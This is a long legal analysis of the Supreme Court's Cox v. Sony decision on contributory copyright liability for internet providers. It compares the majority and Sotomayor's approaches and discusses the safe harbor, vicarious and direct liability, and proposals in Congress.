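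Thomas was on the Court in 2005 and joined neither Ginsburg's opinion nor Breyer's. Breyer accepted the same basic formula as Ginsburg, so the fact that Thomas quoted her in *Cox* does not show which of them he thought had applied it correctly.

### From a shield to proof of intent

In *Betamax*, the test limited when courts could hold a company liable just for selling a product. Souter connected it with intent in *Grokster*, explaining that if an article is "good for nothing else" but infringement, courts can fairly presume that the seller intends people to infringe with it. In *Cox*, Thomas made the absence of substantial lawful uses one of only two ways to prove a provider's intent.

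This may affect who has to produce the evidence. Sony and the *Grokster* companies each gathered evidence of lawful use to defend themselves, and Ginsburg faulted the *Grokster* companies for gathering too little. Thomas wrote that the copyright owner "must show" that a service is tailored to infringement. An owner would therefore have to prove that substantial lawful uses do not exist and, if Breyer was right about the word "capable," that they are unlikely to develop. That would be very hard to prove about a new service. But Thomas did not discuss the burden of proof in detail, and a court might still expect a provider to answer strong evidence of infringement with data about its own users.

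Passing the test also protects a defendant from more claims than it used to. The lawful uses of Sony's machine protected the company from a claim based only on selling it. Under *Cox*, a service with substantial lawful uses is safe from every contributory claim except inducement.

Stevens might not have gone that far for services. In *Betamax*, he set aside lower-court cases that involved "an ongoing relationship" between the direct and contributory infringers at the time of the infringement. He explained that the contributory infringers could control how others used the works. Cox had much less control over its subscribers than a concert manager has over performers or a record store has over sellers, but the passage still supports Ochoa's complaint that the majority ignored the difference between products and services.

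The word "tailored" is a further source of confusion. Under Thomas's definition, whether a service is tailored to infringement depends only on what people can do with it. But "tailored" normally means made to fit a purpose, so a reader could think that a court should examine why the company designed the service as it did. Suppose the founders of a music site build it for pirates, but thousands of musicians could also use it to distribute their own songs. Under the definition, the site is not tailored to infringement. Lower courts should follow the definition, but some judges may be misled by the label and treat a suspicious design as sufficient.

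### Internet access and the missing word "product"

Internet access passes the test easily. Thomas needed only to observe that people use it "for many purposes other than copyright infringement," and Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox was not liable on this ground. According to Ochoa, trial evidence attributed 13 percent of Cox's network traffic to peer-to-peer file sharing. Even if all that sharing infringed, the other 87 percent included ordinary web browsing, email and licensed video. Cox would have passed under any of Stevens's wordings and under either Ginsburg's or Breyer's reading.

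Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) advises that the decision is reassuring for other providers of general-purpose technology, including cloud services and generative AI systems, when a claim rests only on what their users did. That seems right for a service as a whole, unless a plaintiff proves inducement.

Thomas did not mention products, which Sprigman criticized as sloppy. The omission is odd because the test came from a case about a video recorder, and Ginsburg's version referred only to products. Sotomayor's description of the same theory covered both products and services.

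Thomas wrote that "the provider of a service" is liable only if the owner proves one of the two kinds of intent. Read literally, that limit would not protect sellers of products. A company that sold a computer to a known infringer might still face the old material contribution test, while a company that kept supplying him with internet access would not. That would be a strange result, because the seller has less control over what the infringer does next.

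The rest of the opinion makes this reading unlikely. Thomas rejected a Fourth Circuit rule about "supplying a product" to someone the supplier knows will infringe. He would have had little reason to reject it in those terms if he thought it remained good law for products. Lower courts will probably apply the two-route limit to both products and services, although the opinion doesn't expressly say that it covers products.

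### The whole service or one feature

Bloomberg Law's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* warned that the rule in *Cox* might be simple to state but complicated to apply. One complication is what a court should measure when a company offers many functions together.

Suppose a cloud storage company's customers perform 100 million operations a month, including 2 million uses of a button that finds albums online and copies them into a customer's account. Of those 2 million uses, 95 percent infringe. If everything else on the service is lawful, infringement makes up 1.9 percent of all operations, and the service as a whole is clearly not tailored to infringement. But only 5 percent of the button's uses are lawful, so a court that examined the button separately could reach the opposite result.

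*Cox* did not address whether a service's features should be tested separately, because the labels complained about the internet connection itself. Thomas referred to "the provided service," which most naturally means everything the customer receives. Stevens likewise considered the Betamax as one machine and did not ask whether its timer or pause button would pass the test on its own. But neither case involved a feature with an unusually high rate of infringement.

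Ginsburg and Breyer came close to addressing the issue in *Grokster*, where they disagreed about how broadly to define the product. Ginsburg criticized the lower courts for failing to separate lawful uses of the defendants' own programs from lawful uses of peer-to-peer technology in general. Breyer considered the future market for "Grokster-type" software. He thought it irrelevant whether Grokster itself wanted to develop lawful uses, because the rule exists to protect the development of technology. Under his approach, a company might benefit from lawful uses that other companies had found for similar programs.

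The purpose of the staple article rule gives some support for examining a feature separately. The rule prevents copyright owners from gaining control over something that people need for lawful purposes. If the storage company can remove the album button and leave everything else working, holding it liable for the button does not threaten the rest of its business. If courts examined only the service as a whole, a company could protect a piracy tool by attaching it to an email service. The choice between the two approaches could matter in cases such as *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, in which authors are suing an AI developer.

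However, a copyright owner can make almost any service look tailored to infringement by defining the feature narrowly enough. Morpheus let users search specifically for "Top 40" songs, which Souter called "inevitably copyrighted." On its own, that function had almost no lawful use, but the same program could find Shakespeare's plays. Souter avoided this problem by treating the function as evidence of StreamCast's intent, not as a separate product.

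One possible rule would let a court examine a feature separately only if the provider can remove it without damaging lawful functions. Under that rule, a court could examine the album button separately, but not a general search box. This would fit the staple article rule better than always judging the service as a whole, although judges would have to decide which parts of a program a company can remove. Breyer valued the *Betamax* rule partly because it kept judges from having to settle such technical disputes.

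## What a provider's knowledge can prove

A company that has never encouraged infringement, and whose service has many lawful uses, may still know a good deal about what its customers are doing. The record labels argued that a provider that keeps serving an account after repeated infringement notices intends the infringement that follows. Seven justices ruled that such knowledge alone never proves intent. The other two thought it sometimes could, but that the evidence against Cox did not.

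### The *Ben-Hur* film and the liquor sellers

The oldest decision Justice Thomas cited for separating knowledge from intent was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911). The parties agreed on the facts. The Kalem Company hired a man to read *Ben-Hur* and write a scenario from parts of it, then staged and filmed the scenes. It advertised the result as a spectacle "in Sixteen Magnificent Scenes," with costumes from the Metropolitan Opera House. It sold the films to wholesalers, and theaters showed them to the public.

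The owner of the novel's copyright had the exclusive right to dramatize it. Justice Holmes compared the film to a pantomime and held that showing it in public was a dramatization. But Kalem had not shown it to anyone, and it argued that it was not responsible for what happened after the sale. As Ochoa explains, the Second Circuit had held that the film did not infringe the novel's copyright until someone exhibited it, and Holmes assumed this was correct. Kalem was therefore in much the same position as someone who sells a lawful article that the buyer uses unlawfully. The Second Circuit had accepted that people could use the films innocently, for private amusement. It found Kalem liable anyway because the company had advertised to theater owners in the hope that they would show the films publicly.

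Holmes acknowledged that "nice questions" can arise about when the seller of an ordinary article becomes the buyer's accomplice. He gave the example of a liquor seller, whose "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" that the buyer is contemplating an unlawful use is not enough to connect the seller with it. Kalem's case raised no such questions, because the company had "invoked by advertisement" the infringing use and had made the films especially for it.

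The liquor example came from a dispute that Holmes had decided twice as a judge on the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court. Chester Graves and others sold liquor in Massachusetts to Walter Johnson, a hotel keeper from Maine who planned to resell it illegally at home, and then sued him for the price. In *Graves v. Johnson* (1892), Holmes ruled against the sellers because the trial judge had found that they wanted Johnson to make the illegal sales and meant to help him. The findings at a second trial were that the sellers' agent had correctly guessed Johnson's plan, but that the sellers did not care what he did with the liquor, and Johnson knew they did not care. In *Graves v. Johnson* (1901), Holmes let them collect.

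The two rulings are good support for treating indifference differently from desire, but weaker support for protecting Cox. The sellers only wanted payment for their goods, and nobody was asking them to pay for harm Johnson had caused. Holmes also described their knowledge as only "an uncommunicated inference" about what Johnson was likely to do, and noted that Johnson was free to change his mind. Cox, by contrast, had received repeated reports about the same accounts.

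Thomas also made the passage in *Kalem* a little stronger when he paraphrased it. Holmes was discussing a seller who knows that a buyer "is contemplating" an unlawful use, while Thomas described a seller who knows that the buyer "will use" the product unlawfully, which is much more certain. Holmes did not need the passage to decide the case, because Kalem had done much more than know about an unlawful use.

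### Four states of mind

The word "knowledge" can hide large differences in what a provider knows and how sure it is. A provider might:

- know that some of its users infringe, without knowing which ones;
- know which account someone has used to infringe;
- be substantially certain that a particular person will infringe again;
- want people to infringe.

Sony was in the first position when it sold video recorders. The passage Thomas quoted from *Betamax* concerns a seller with good reason to know that its customers "may" make unauthorized copies. *Kalem* comes closer to the third, although the liquor sellers could only guess what one buyer would do. The passage Thomas quoted from footnote 12 of *Grokster* is about failing to prevent infringement and does not discuss knowledge.

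He did not use a more helpful sentence from *Grokster*, in which Justice Souter wrote that "mere knowledge of infringing potential or of actual infringing uses" would not make a distributor liable for inducement. Ochoa emphasizes the words about actual uses. The sentence still does not quite settle the labels' claim, because Souter was explaining the inducement rule, and the software companies in *Grokster* could not tell when someone copied a particular file.

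Thomas introduced his ruling as one about a company that serves the general public, knowing that "some" people will infringe. Ochoa thinks this adds little to existing law, since it is essentially the *Betamax* holding with "service" in place of "product." He says the majority attacks a straw man in its later paragraph on mere knowledge. The labels had argued that Cox was liable because it kept serving accounts it had been warned about, not because piracy exists on the internet.

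The ruling nevertheless covers that argument. Thomas wrote that holding Cox liable for failing to disconnect "infringing accounts" would expand the law. He also rejected the Fourth Circuit's rule about supplying a product to someone the supplier knows will infringe, and that knowledge is the third state of mind. A copyright owner could cite his introduction to argue that *Cox* protects only providers with general knowledge, but that reading would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion or the facts of the case. Although Thomas's reasons mostly concern the first state of mind, his rule covers the first three.

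The third kind of knowledge, certainty that a customer will infringe, is the hardest to separate from intent. In the BMG case, the Fourth Circuit had treated the two as equivalent, following a principle in the Second Restatement of Torts, a widely used summary of American tort law. Thomas did not mention this principle or explain why copyright law should be different. Whether the two are equivalent doesn't matter under his rule, because a provider can be certain that a customer will infringe without encouraging him to do so or selling him a service with no lawful use.

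It is also unclear how often a notice could make anyone substantially certain of further infringement. If Cox's warnings and suspensions worked nearly as well as it claimed, an early notice was poor evidence that infringement would continue after a warning. Three or four notices are better evidence that someone will use the connection to infringe again, though they still don't identify that person.

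After *Cox*, a provider has less to gain from avoiding knowledge of infringement. Under the Fourth Circuit's old test, a jury could treat deliberate avoidance, such as deleting notices unread, as knowledge. Now a provider can read every notice it receives and still not be contributorily liable, as long as it doesn't encourage infringement or sell a service tailored to it.

### A service the provider can cut off

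An internet provider can disconnect a customer, and each month it continues the service, it gives more help and knows more than it did before. Ochoa therefore objects to deciding *Cox* based on cases about products. The Fourth Circuit's example of leased video recorders raises the same issue for a physical machine.

AEI's *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* interprets the ruling as extending *Betamax*'s protection to companies with continuing customer relationships, even if they could in theory monitor and control misuse. That describes the result fairly but doesn't explain why the relationship should make no difference.

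Cotropia and Gibson's answer, that a provider like Cox cannot stop infringement without also stopping lawful use, depends partly on when the provider knows about the infringement. *Brief of Amici Curiae Christopher Cotropia & James Gibson* (2025) explained to the Court before the decision that a company was traditionally liable only if it knew about the infringement while it was still helping with it. YouTube is not liable as soon as it receives a notice about a pirated video, because it first gets a chance to take the video down. If it leaves the video up, it is helping with an infringement that it knows about and could stop.

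An internet provider receives a notice only after the transfer is over, so it can use the notice only to predict that someone will infringe over the same connection later. The professors compare the provider to a telephone company, which is not liable when a customer slanders someone during a call.

The brief argued that a prediction of future infringement could make a technology company liable only if the technology had no substantial lawful use or the company induced the infringement. These are the two routes to liability the Court adopted. The brief also kept the older form of liability for ongoing infringement, but Thomas did not.

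The argument from timing is strong, but courts have sometimes held people liable for failing to act on what they knew about past infringement. In *Fonovisa v. Cherry Auction* (1996), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim against the operator of a swap meet where vendors sold pirated recordings. Cotropia and Gibson answer that the operator could see new infringement as it happened and shut it down. Cox could not watch its subscribers in the same way.

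They also point to the trial court's trouble in the BMG case when BMG asked for an injunction against Cox. Cox asked whether it would have to disconnect people after one notice or two, and what it should do if ten notices arrived within a minute, if a neighbor had used the connection, or if a subscriber's computer had a virus. The judge called the questions "well-founded" and refused the injunction. The professors ask how Cox could have known the answers five years earlier, when the notices that made it liable began to arrive.

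These questions show that the old standard was vague, but not that it was impossible to violate. Juries regularly apply vague standards, such as the rule that drivers must take reasonable care. Still, the vagueness was more dangerous here than in an ordinary lawsuit, because a provider that misjudged the standard could face up to $150,000 in damages for each song.

The professors think it would not matter if Cox knew exactly who was infringing. If a man who lives alone pirates films every evening over the connection he uses for work during the day, his provider cannot stop the piracy without also stopping the work. The professors apply the same reasoning to Justice Sotomayor's example of a customer who says he wants a connection for piracy.

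Sotomayor gave another example that fits this reasoning less well. Under the majority's rule, a provider would not be liable for selling a connection to a company it knows runs a website containing only pirated works. Disconnecting that company would interrupt very little lawful use. If the test is whether a provider can stop infringement and leave lawful use alone, this provider seems to fail it.

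### Aiding and abetting

Sotomayor would have let copyright owners rely on the common law of aiding and abetting, under which a person who helps with a wrong can be liable for it. She thought the labels' claim that Cox had materially contributed to infringement came from that law. She considered it irrelevant that Congress usually creates secondary liability expressly, as Thomas had observed, because the Court had held more than 40 years earlier that the Copyright Act provides for it implicitly. The justices had to apply that precedent fairly, she argued, whatever they now thought of it.

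Boyden and Sotomayor disagreed about the mental state required for aiding and abetting. In a brief supporting the labels, Boyden (2025) argued that knowledge was the required mental state for both civil aiding and abetting and contributory infringement, and that the jury had seen ample evidence that Cox knew and had given substantial help. Citing two recent decisions, Sotomayor wrote that the helper must intend the wrongdoer to succeed.

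The first was *Twitter v. Taamneh*. A member of the Islamic State had killed a man named Alassaf at the Reina nightclub in Turkey. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), his family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a statute that covers anyone who aids and abets international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance." The family alleged that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit members and raise money. It also alleged that their algorithms promoted the group's posts and that the companies did too little to remove them.

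The Court unanimously rejected the claim. As Sotomayor summarized the ruling, aiding and abetting means taking part in a wrong "consciously and culpably" to help it succeed. The family had not alleged that the companies gave the group's accounts any "special treatment," and the platforms' connection to the attack was remote.

Thomas wrote the *Taamneh* opinion but did not cite it in *Cox*. It would have helped him show that knowing about misuse is not the same as intending it, but it would have given less support for limiting liability to exactly two routes, because he had written in it that aiding and abetting does not lend itself to "crisp, bright-line distinctions."

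Sotomayor did not think that a copyright owner always needs separate proof of what a provider wanted. She cited the Restatement's rule on substantial certainty and gave the example of someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. A court could find that the giver intentionally aided the shooting even if he hoped nobody would be hurt. This restores part of Boyden's position, because a person who is certain enough of a result can count as intending it, even though knowledge is not enough in general.

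She used her other main precedent, *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, to address how specific that knowledge must be. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. A federal statute protects the gun industry from many lawsuits, so Mexico tried to show that the companies had taken part in unlawful sales (The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025)). The manufacturers sold guns to distributors, who sold them to dealers, and some dealers sold them to traffickers.

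SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) reports another unanimous ruling for the defendants. The Court had "little doubt" that some unlawful sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale. Because it accused all the manufacturers of helping an unknown number of unnamed dealers, it needed to allege "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance." The manufacturers had not treated the lawbreaking dealers differently from the others and did not control the distributors. Mexico also had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew, or could find out, which dealers were supplying the cartels.

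According to Howe's *Justices reject Mexico's suit*, Justice Jackson noted in a separate opinion that Mexico had not identified "the dealers who would be the principals," meaning the people who had actually broken the law. The following March, she joined Sotomayor's opinion in *Cox*, which relied on a similar gap in the labels' evidence.

### The person behind the connection

Sotomayor reasoned that most internet traffic is lawful and that selling a connection is not inherently wrongful. The labels therefore needed to show that Cox meant to help with particular acts of infringement. They could not, because of a gap in Cox's knowledge that she called "fatal." A notice identified the connection but not the person who had used it.

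She gave the example of a single-family home. After three notices, Cox would know that someone was substantially certain to infringe again over the home's connection. But it would not know which family member was responsible, or whether a neighbor had the Wi-Fi password. She thought it unreasonable to infer that Cox intended to help an unknown person infringe just because it kept the home connected.

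The gap is wider for the smaller regional providers that buy internet service from Cox and resell it to thousands of customers. Sotomayor compared them to the distributors in *Smith & Wesson*. Some of the regional providers' customers will misuse a lawful service, and Cox controls neither the providers nor those customers. She reached the same conclusion about university housing, hospitals and military bases.

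Thomas also noted the gap, writing that if someone downloads music illegally at a coffee shop, the internet provider cannot tell which customer did it. But he mentioned this only when describing the facts, and his rule does not depend on it. If a provider could reliably identify who was using a connection, Sotomayor's main reason for ruling in Cox's favor would no longer apply, but Thomas's rule would protect the provider as much as before.

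The Fourth Circuit had treated the evidence as more specific than it was. In a passage that Ochoa quotes, it wrote that Cox had traced infringement to "specific users," but Cox had traced it only to accounts. The difference may be small when a subscriber lives alone, but it matters a great deal in a dormitory, where many people can use the same account.

Sotomayor's reasoning works well for the regional provider and the university but is less convincing for the household. In *Smith & Wesson*, two layers of independent businesses stood between the manufacturers and the traffickers, whereas a family buys its connection directly from Cox. The notices also concerned particular songs and connections, and Mexico had nothing so specific.

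She also did not explain why her rule on substantial certainty required Cox to know who would infringe. Under the Restatement, the test is whether a person knows that a result is substantially certain, and she accepted that after three notices Cox would know this about infringement on a home's connection. A man who delivers a gun to a house, knowing that one of two brothers there will shoot their neighbor, could hardly defend himself by saying he didn't know which brother would do it.

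One possible answer is that the other people in the house have lawful reasons to use the connection, so a provider that keeps it running may only mean to serve them. There is no similar explanation in the example of the man with the gun. The other possible answer is that a shooting is far worse than a pirated song. In his 1901 opinion in the liquor case, Holmes suggested that how closely a seller must be connected to a wrong could depend on "the gravity of the evil apprehended." Sotomayor did not make that argument, but it would explain the difference between her examples better than the uncertainty about who was infringing.

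She also concluded that the labels had shown at most that Cox was indifferent, without discussing internal messages such as the prediction that one customer would "likely fail again." That prediction fell short of certainty, and the customer may have shared his connection. Still, if knowledge can sometimes prove intent, a court would expect to find the evidence in messages like this, and she could have explained why they were not enough.

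Ochoa would have preferred Sotomayor's approach, which he says would have preserved the existing case law while making clear that losing internet access is a disproportionate penalty for alleged infringement. He seems to overstate how much of the case law it would have preserved. The material contribution test required only knowledge and substantial help, but Sotomayor would also require an intent that the infringement succeed. Her approach would have kept the claim available but made it considerably harder to win.

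### Three accounts under both rules

The two approaches lead to the same result in most internet-access cases. They differ when the provider knows both who is infringing and what that person plans to do next. In each of these invented cases, a provider sells an ordinary connection, does nothing to encourage infringement, and keeps the account open.

| Account | What the provider knows | Majority's rule | Sotomayor's approach |
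|---|---|---|---|
| A university with 6,000 students in its dormitories and 900 notices in a year | Someone there will infringe again | Not liable | Not liable |
| A family of four with five notices, none of whom admits anything | Someone will probably infringe again over this connection | Not liable | Not liable |
| A man who lives alone, has 20 notices, and writes that he wants faster service so that he can keep pirating films | Who is infringing and what he plans to do | Not liable | Possibly liable |

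Sotomayor did not decide a case like the third. She mentioned single-user accounts only when listing the kinds of customers Cox serves. But she criticized the majority for protecting a provider that sells a connection to a self-declared pirate, which suggests she thought such a provider could be liable.

The copyright owner would still have to prove what the provider knew. A visitor's infringement might have prompted some of the notices, and the man could change his mind. A boast to a salesperson alone would not make anyone substantially certain of what he will do. Twenty notices followed by a written admission come much closer, and a jury could reasonably find that the provider upgraded his service knowing that he would keep infringing.

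The old liquor cases leave the question open. This customer has put his plans in writing, whereas the sellers in the 1901 case, as Holmes stressed, had only guessed at Johnson's. But Holmes had also written in 1892 that if a seller knows of a buyer's unlawful plan and is indifferent to it, "it may be doubtful whether the connection is sufficient."

A small change in the facts could make the provider's position worse. Suppose it normally suspends accounts after ten notices but exempts this man because he pays for its most expensive plan. Under Sotomayor's approach, that looks like the special treatment that was missing in *Taamneh*. The majority's rule would probably still protect the provider, since failing to suspend an account is not active encouragement. But if a salesperson wrote back to recommend the faster plan because films would download in half the time, the copyright owner would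 have at least the beginnings of an inducement claim.

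## The safe harbor and the other routes to liability after Cox

The record labels also made an argument that did not depend on what Cox wanted. To qualify for the safe harbor, a provider must have a policy of terminating repeat infringers. The labels argued that a provider would have little reason to accept this condition if it could keep serving known infringers without ever being liable, so Congress must have assumed in 1998 that a provider that did so could be liable.

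### What the safe harbor implies about liability

According to Haug Partners' *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy*, the labels argued that the safe harbor would have no effect if providers were liable only for inducement or for a service tailored to infringement. Justice Thomas replied that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act "merely creates new defenses from liability" and does not expressly make providers liable for serving known infringers. He also quoted section 512(l), under which failing to qualify for the safe harbor "shall not bear adversely upon" a provider's defense that its conduct was lawful.

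Libraries have faced a similar argument about section 108 of the Copyright Act, which lets them make certain copies without permission. *Observations on Cox v. Sony* notes that copyright owners suing the digital library HathiTrust and the Internet Archive argued that a library acting outside section 108 must be infringing. But such copying may still be lawful for another reason, such as fair use.

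The labels cited the safe harbor as evidence of what Congress thought the law already was, and section 512(l) doesn't settle that. Thomas's answer would be complete if they had claimed that the safe harbor itself created a duty to disconnect people. A better answer is that Congress may not have known what the law was. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), internet companies wanted the 1998 law because they feared uncertainty about whether they were liable. A company that could owe enormous damages might well want protection even against a claim it would probably defeat.

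The labels also overstated their point. The safe harbor covers direct and vicarious claims as well, and *Cox* did not restrict those.

Ochoa suggests another answer the majority could have given. Congress excused access providers, unlike hosts, from notice and takedown, so trying to make Cox liable by sending it thousands of notices contradicted that choice. This argument is only partly persuasive, because Congress still expected access providers to terminate repeat infringers, and a provider that ignored every notice would have trouble finding out who they were.

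### Access providers

Justice Sotomayor thought the ruling upset the balance Congress had struck between copyright owners and online companies. She wrote that it "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence," because internet providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability," regardless of what they know about their users or do about it. CircleID's *No Safe Harbor* argues that the Court has in effect created a much broader safe harbor for providers that "just do nothing."

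Sotomayor is mostly right about access providers. A company that only sells connections now faces little risk from contributory claims, and its other risks are small too. To keep the safe harbor, it would have to turn away paying customers for protection from lawsuits it would probably win anyway. A cautious provider might still keep a termination policy, which could be lenient, in case Congress changes the law or a court takes a broad view of vicarious liability.

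Sotomayor's own approach would also have made the safe harbor much less valuable to access providers. Under her approach, a provider could be liable for infringement by only a few customers, mainly people who live alone and have made their plans to infringe clear. Much of the change she complained about therefore follows from a conclusion she shared with the majority.

Her warning is less accurate for hosting providers. They have also gained much protection from contributory claims but are more exposed to vicarious and direct ones.

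### Vicarious liability and the flat fee

The Fourth Circuit had rejected vicarious liability because Cox's subscribers paid a flat monthly fee no matter what they did online. The labels pointed out that subscribers with 20 or more notices paid higher monthly fees because they used more data. The court replied that lawful streaming, video games, or many people sharing a connection can also lead to high data use. The labels had no evidence that anyone chose Cox, or paid it more, for the opportunity to infringe.

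The labels challenged this ruling in their own petition to the Supreme Court, No. 24-181. They asked whether a company must expect to profit from the infringement itself or only from the enterprise in which it occurs. The docket (U.S. Supreme Court, *Sony Music Entertainment, et al., Petitioners v. Cox Communications, Inc., et al*, 2024) lists supporting briefs from the Copyright Alliance and from music and publishing associations. The Court denied the petition in June 2025, but a denial does not mean that the justices agreed with the Fourth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in only five states.

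The Fourth Circuit's reading seems better. Every business expects to profit from its own enterprise, so under the broader reading the profit requirement would exclude almost no commercial company. The department store in the classic example took a percentage of each sale, so it earned money every time someone bought a pirated record, whereas Cox earned nothing extra when a subscriber downloaded a song.

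Many hosts are closer to the store's position. Suppose a video site earns $4 in advertising for every 1,000 views, and someone uploads a pirated film that gets 500,000 views. The site earns $2,000 from the film. It can also delete the film and close the uploader's account, so it has more control over the infringement than Google had over the websites that copied Perfect 10's photographs.

The Supreme Court did not address vicarious liability in *Cox*. Vicarious liability requires neither knowledge nor intent, so the two-route limit on contributory liability is no defense to a vicarious claim. Ochoa predicts that some lower courts will hold advertising-supported services vicariously liable, and notes that most courts already treat the ability to cut off a user as sufficient control. Rub likewise expects judges to find control in how a platform works and a financial benefit in its business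 model, now that contributory claims are harder to win. Ochoa thinks, however, that an honest reading of *Cox* should make courts equally reluctant to hold access providers vicariously liable.

### Direct liability and volitional conduct

A direct claim also avoids the dispute about intent, but most courts require volitional conduct, meaning that the defendant itself must have caused the copy or performance. The term is a little misleading, because the defendant need not have wanted to infringe. If a customer photocopies a novel in a copy shop, the customer makes the copy and the owner only supplies the machine. The same reasoning protects operators of automated online systems that store or send whatever users choose.

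An access provider is fairly safe from direct claims, since its customers decide what to send and it keeps no copy for others to view. A host stores the file on its own computers and sends it to everyone who asks. Ochoa points out that storing the file exposes the host to direct liability under the "server test," which protected Google from direct liability for Perfect 10's full-size photographs. The host's main defense is that a user chose to post the file and the host's system responded automatically.

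Rub considers that defense fragile. It has little basis in the text of the Copyright Act, courts apply it unevenly, and the Supreme Court has never clearly endorsed it. The Court could have done so in 2014, in a case against Aereo, a company that streamed broadcast television over the internet. Justice Scalia, in dissent, would have applied the volitional-conduct requirement. Justice Breyer's majority opinion didn't mention it, and held Aereo liable because its system resembled a cable company. Scalia warned of decades of confusion, but the Second, Fifth and Ninth Circuits went on applying the requirement, citing his dissent. Lower courts could also narrow the requirement.

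A copyright owner might argue that the user's upload was automatic but that the host made its own choice when it received an accurate notice and left the file up. One district court accepted a similar argument against Twitter. Rub finds that decision strange, and his doubts seem justified. The argument would make a company directly liable for knowing about an infringement and failing to stop it, which is roughly the theory that *Cox* rejected. It would also be odd to call a company the direct infringer for failing to act. But *Cox* concerned only contributory liability, so its holding does not prevent a court from accepting the argument.

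### Why hosts still honor takedown notices

The safe harbor protects a host from damages under all of these theories. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* advises that most service providers will want to keep following the safe harbor's requirements for additional protection. Ochoa agrees and thinks they have a strong incentive to do so.

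The safe harbor can also protect a host from damages on vicarious claims, because courts require more control to take away the safe harbor than to establish vicarious liability. A host with only the ordinary powers to delete files and cut off users could therefore be vicariously liable and still owe no damages.

Damages can be large compared with the cost of deleting files. Under *Cox*, a host that ignored accurate notices about 200 pirated films would probably defeat the studios' contributory claim if it had done nothing to encourage the uploads and most of its videos were lawful. But if the studios won on a vicarious or direct theory, the host would owe between $150,000 and $6 million in statutory damages, or up to $30 million if the infringement was willful, which the notices would help prove. The host would owe nothing if it had promptly removed the films and met the other conditions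 of the safe harbor.

Takedowns may also help a host defend against a claim of inducement. Ochoa observes that a host that removes infringing files at least appears to discourage infringement, and Thomas mentioned Cox's warnings when he explained why Cox had not induced infringement.

These reasons are weaker for a host that has already lost the safe harbor, for example because it never adopted a policy for repeat infringers. Removing a file would still limit the host's losses on that file but would no longer protect it from damages. Ochoa thinks these companies will be the hard test of whether lower courts apply *Cox* as written or avoid following it.

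### The Copyright Office and its critics

Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, has been the most prominent official critic of the decision. She called it "somewhat cataclysmic" (Cicero 2026, *New Legislation May Be Necessary To Fix Flawed Cox Ruling*). Rub quotes her as suggesting that the Court "put little thought" into its opinion's implications.

On May 12, 2026, Perlmutter testified before the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee. Senator Mazie Hirono asked whether *Cox* had changed the balance Congress struck in 1998. Perlmutter answered that the decision had left "a bit of a hole in the law" where contributory infringement used to be (Donaldson, 2026, *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?*). She suggested that Congress could write contributory infringement into the statute or directly address infringement through online providers. She also mentioned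 no-fault injunctions, which are court orders to block a website regardless of whether the internet provider did anything wrong.

Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, replied that the decision did not approve of piracy, gut copyright law or tell internet providers to ignore infringement. That is true in a narrow sense, because people who share music without permission are still infringing and Thomas did not advise anyone to ignore notices. But Perlmutter was concerned about incentives, and an access provider that ignores notices is now very unlikely to be held liable.

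Band objects that Perlmutter's hostility to *Cox* reflects her own views, not those of the United States, because the Solicitor General had supported Cox. But the Solicitor General argues cases for the government, while Perlmutter, as Register, has a statutory duty to advise Congress on copyright, which includes telling it when a court decision may call for a new law.

The Recording Industry Association of America said it was "disappointed" that the Court had overturned a verdict about "mass-scale copyright infringement" (TechSpot). The technology industry was pleased. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, called the decision "a win for sensible, sustainable copyright policy" and said that damages claims had been "running amok." The decision made it harder to hold a provider liable for contributing to infringement, but a company that loses on a direct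 or vicarious theory faces the same range of statutory damages as before. CCIA (2026), the association's announcement, was therefore wrong to credit the justices with setting clear boundaries on those damages.

Other supporters care more about speech than money. Cathy Gellis argues in Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision* (2026) that making platforms liable for users' conduct pressures them to censor those users, and that accepting this pressure in copyright law made it easier to justify elsewhere. Research libraries also side with Cox. The Association of Research Libraries' *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* (2026) states that the association would likely oppose a bill to close the gap Perlmutter described.

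### What Congress has considered

Congress could change the test because the Court was interpreting a statute, not the Constitution. The Congressional Research Service suggests that an amendment could define material contribution to infringement, specify how much knowledge or intent is required, or list the kinds of evidence that prove intent. Congress could also give providers new incentives to follow the safe harbor's rules, or make some of those rules mandatory.

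The simplest amendment would restore the material contribution test, but it would also bring back the problem of deciding when a provider must disconnect a household or a hospital because of notices about an unidentified person. A narrower amendment could apply only to companies that can remove the file a notice identifies. It would make a host liable for ignoring an accurate notice without changing the rule for access providers. This is close to the distinction Cotropia and Gibson draw between companies that can stop infringement selectively and those that can't.

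Lawmakers have shown more interest in blocking websites. On June 30, 2026, a House subcommittee held a hearing called "A Midlife Crisis? IP and the Internet After 40." According to Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026), several of the six witnesses supported letting courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites. Witnesses also discussed how quickly a host must remove a file for the removal to count as "expeditious." Chris Floyd of the film company Amblin Entertainment wanted Congress to refine the 1998 law rather than retreat from it.

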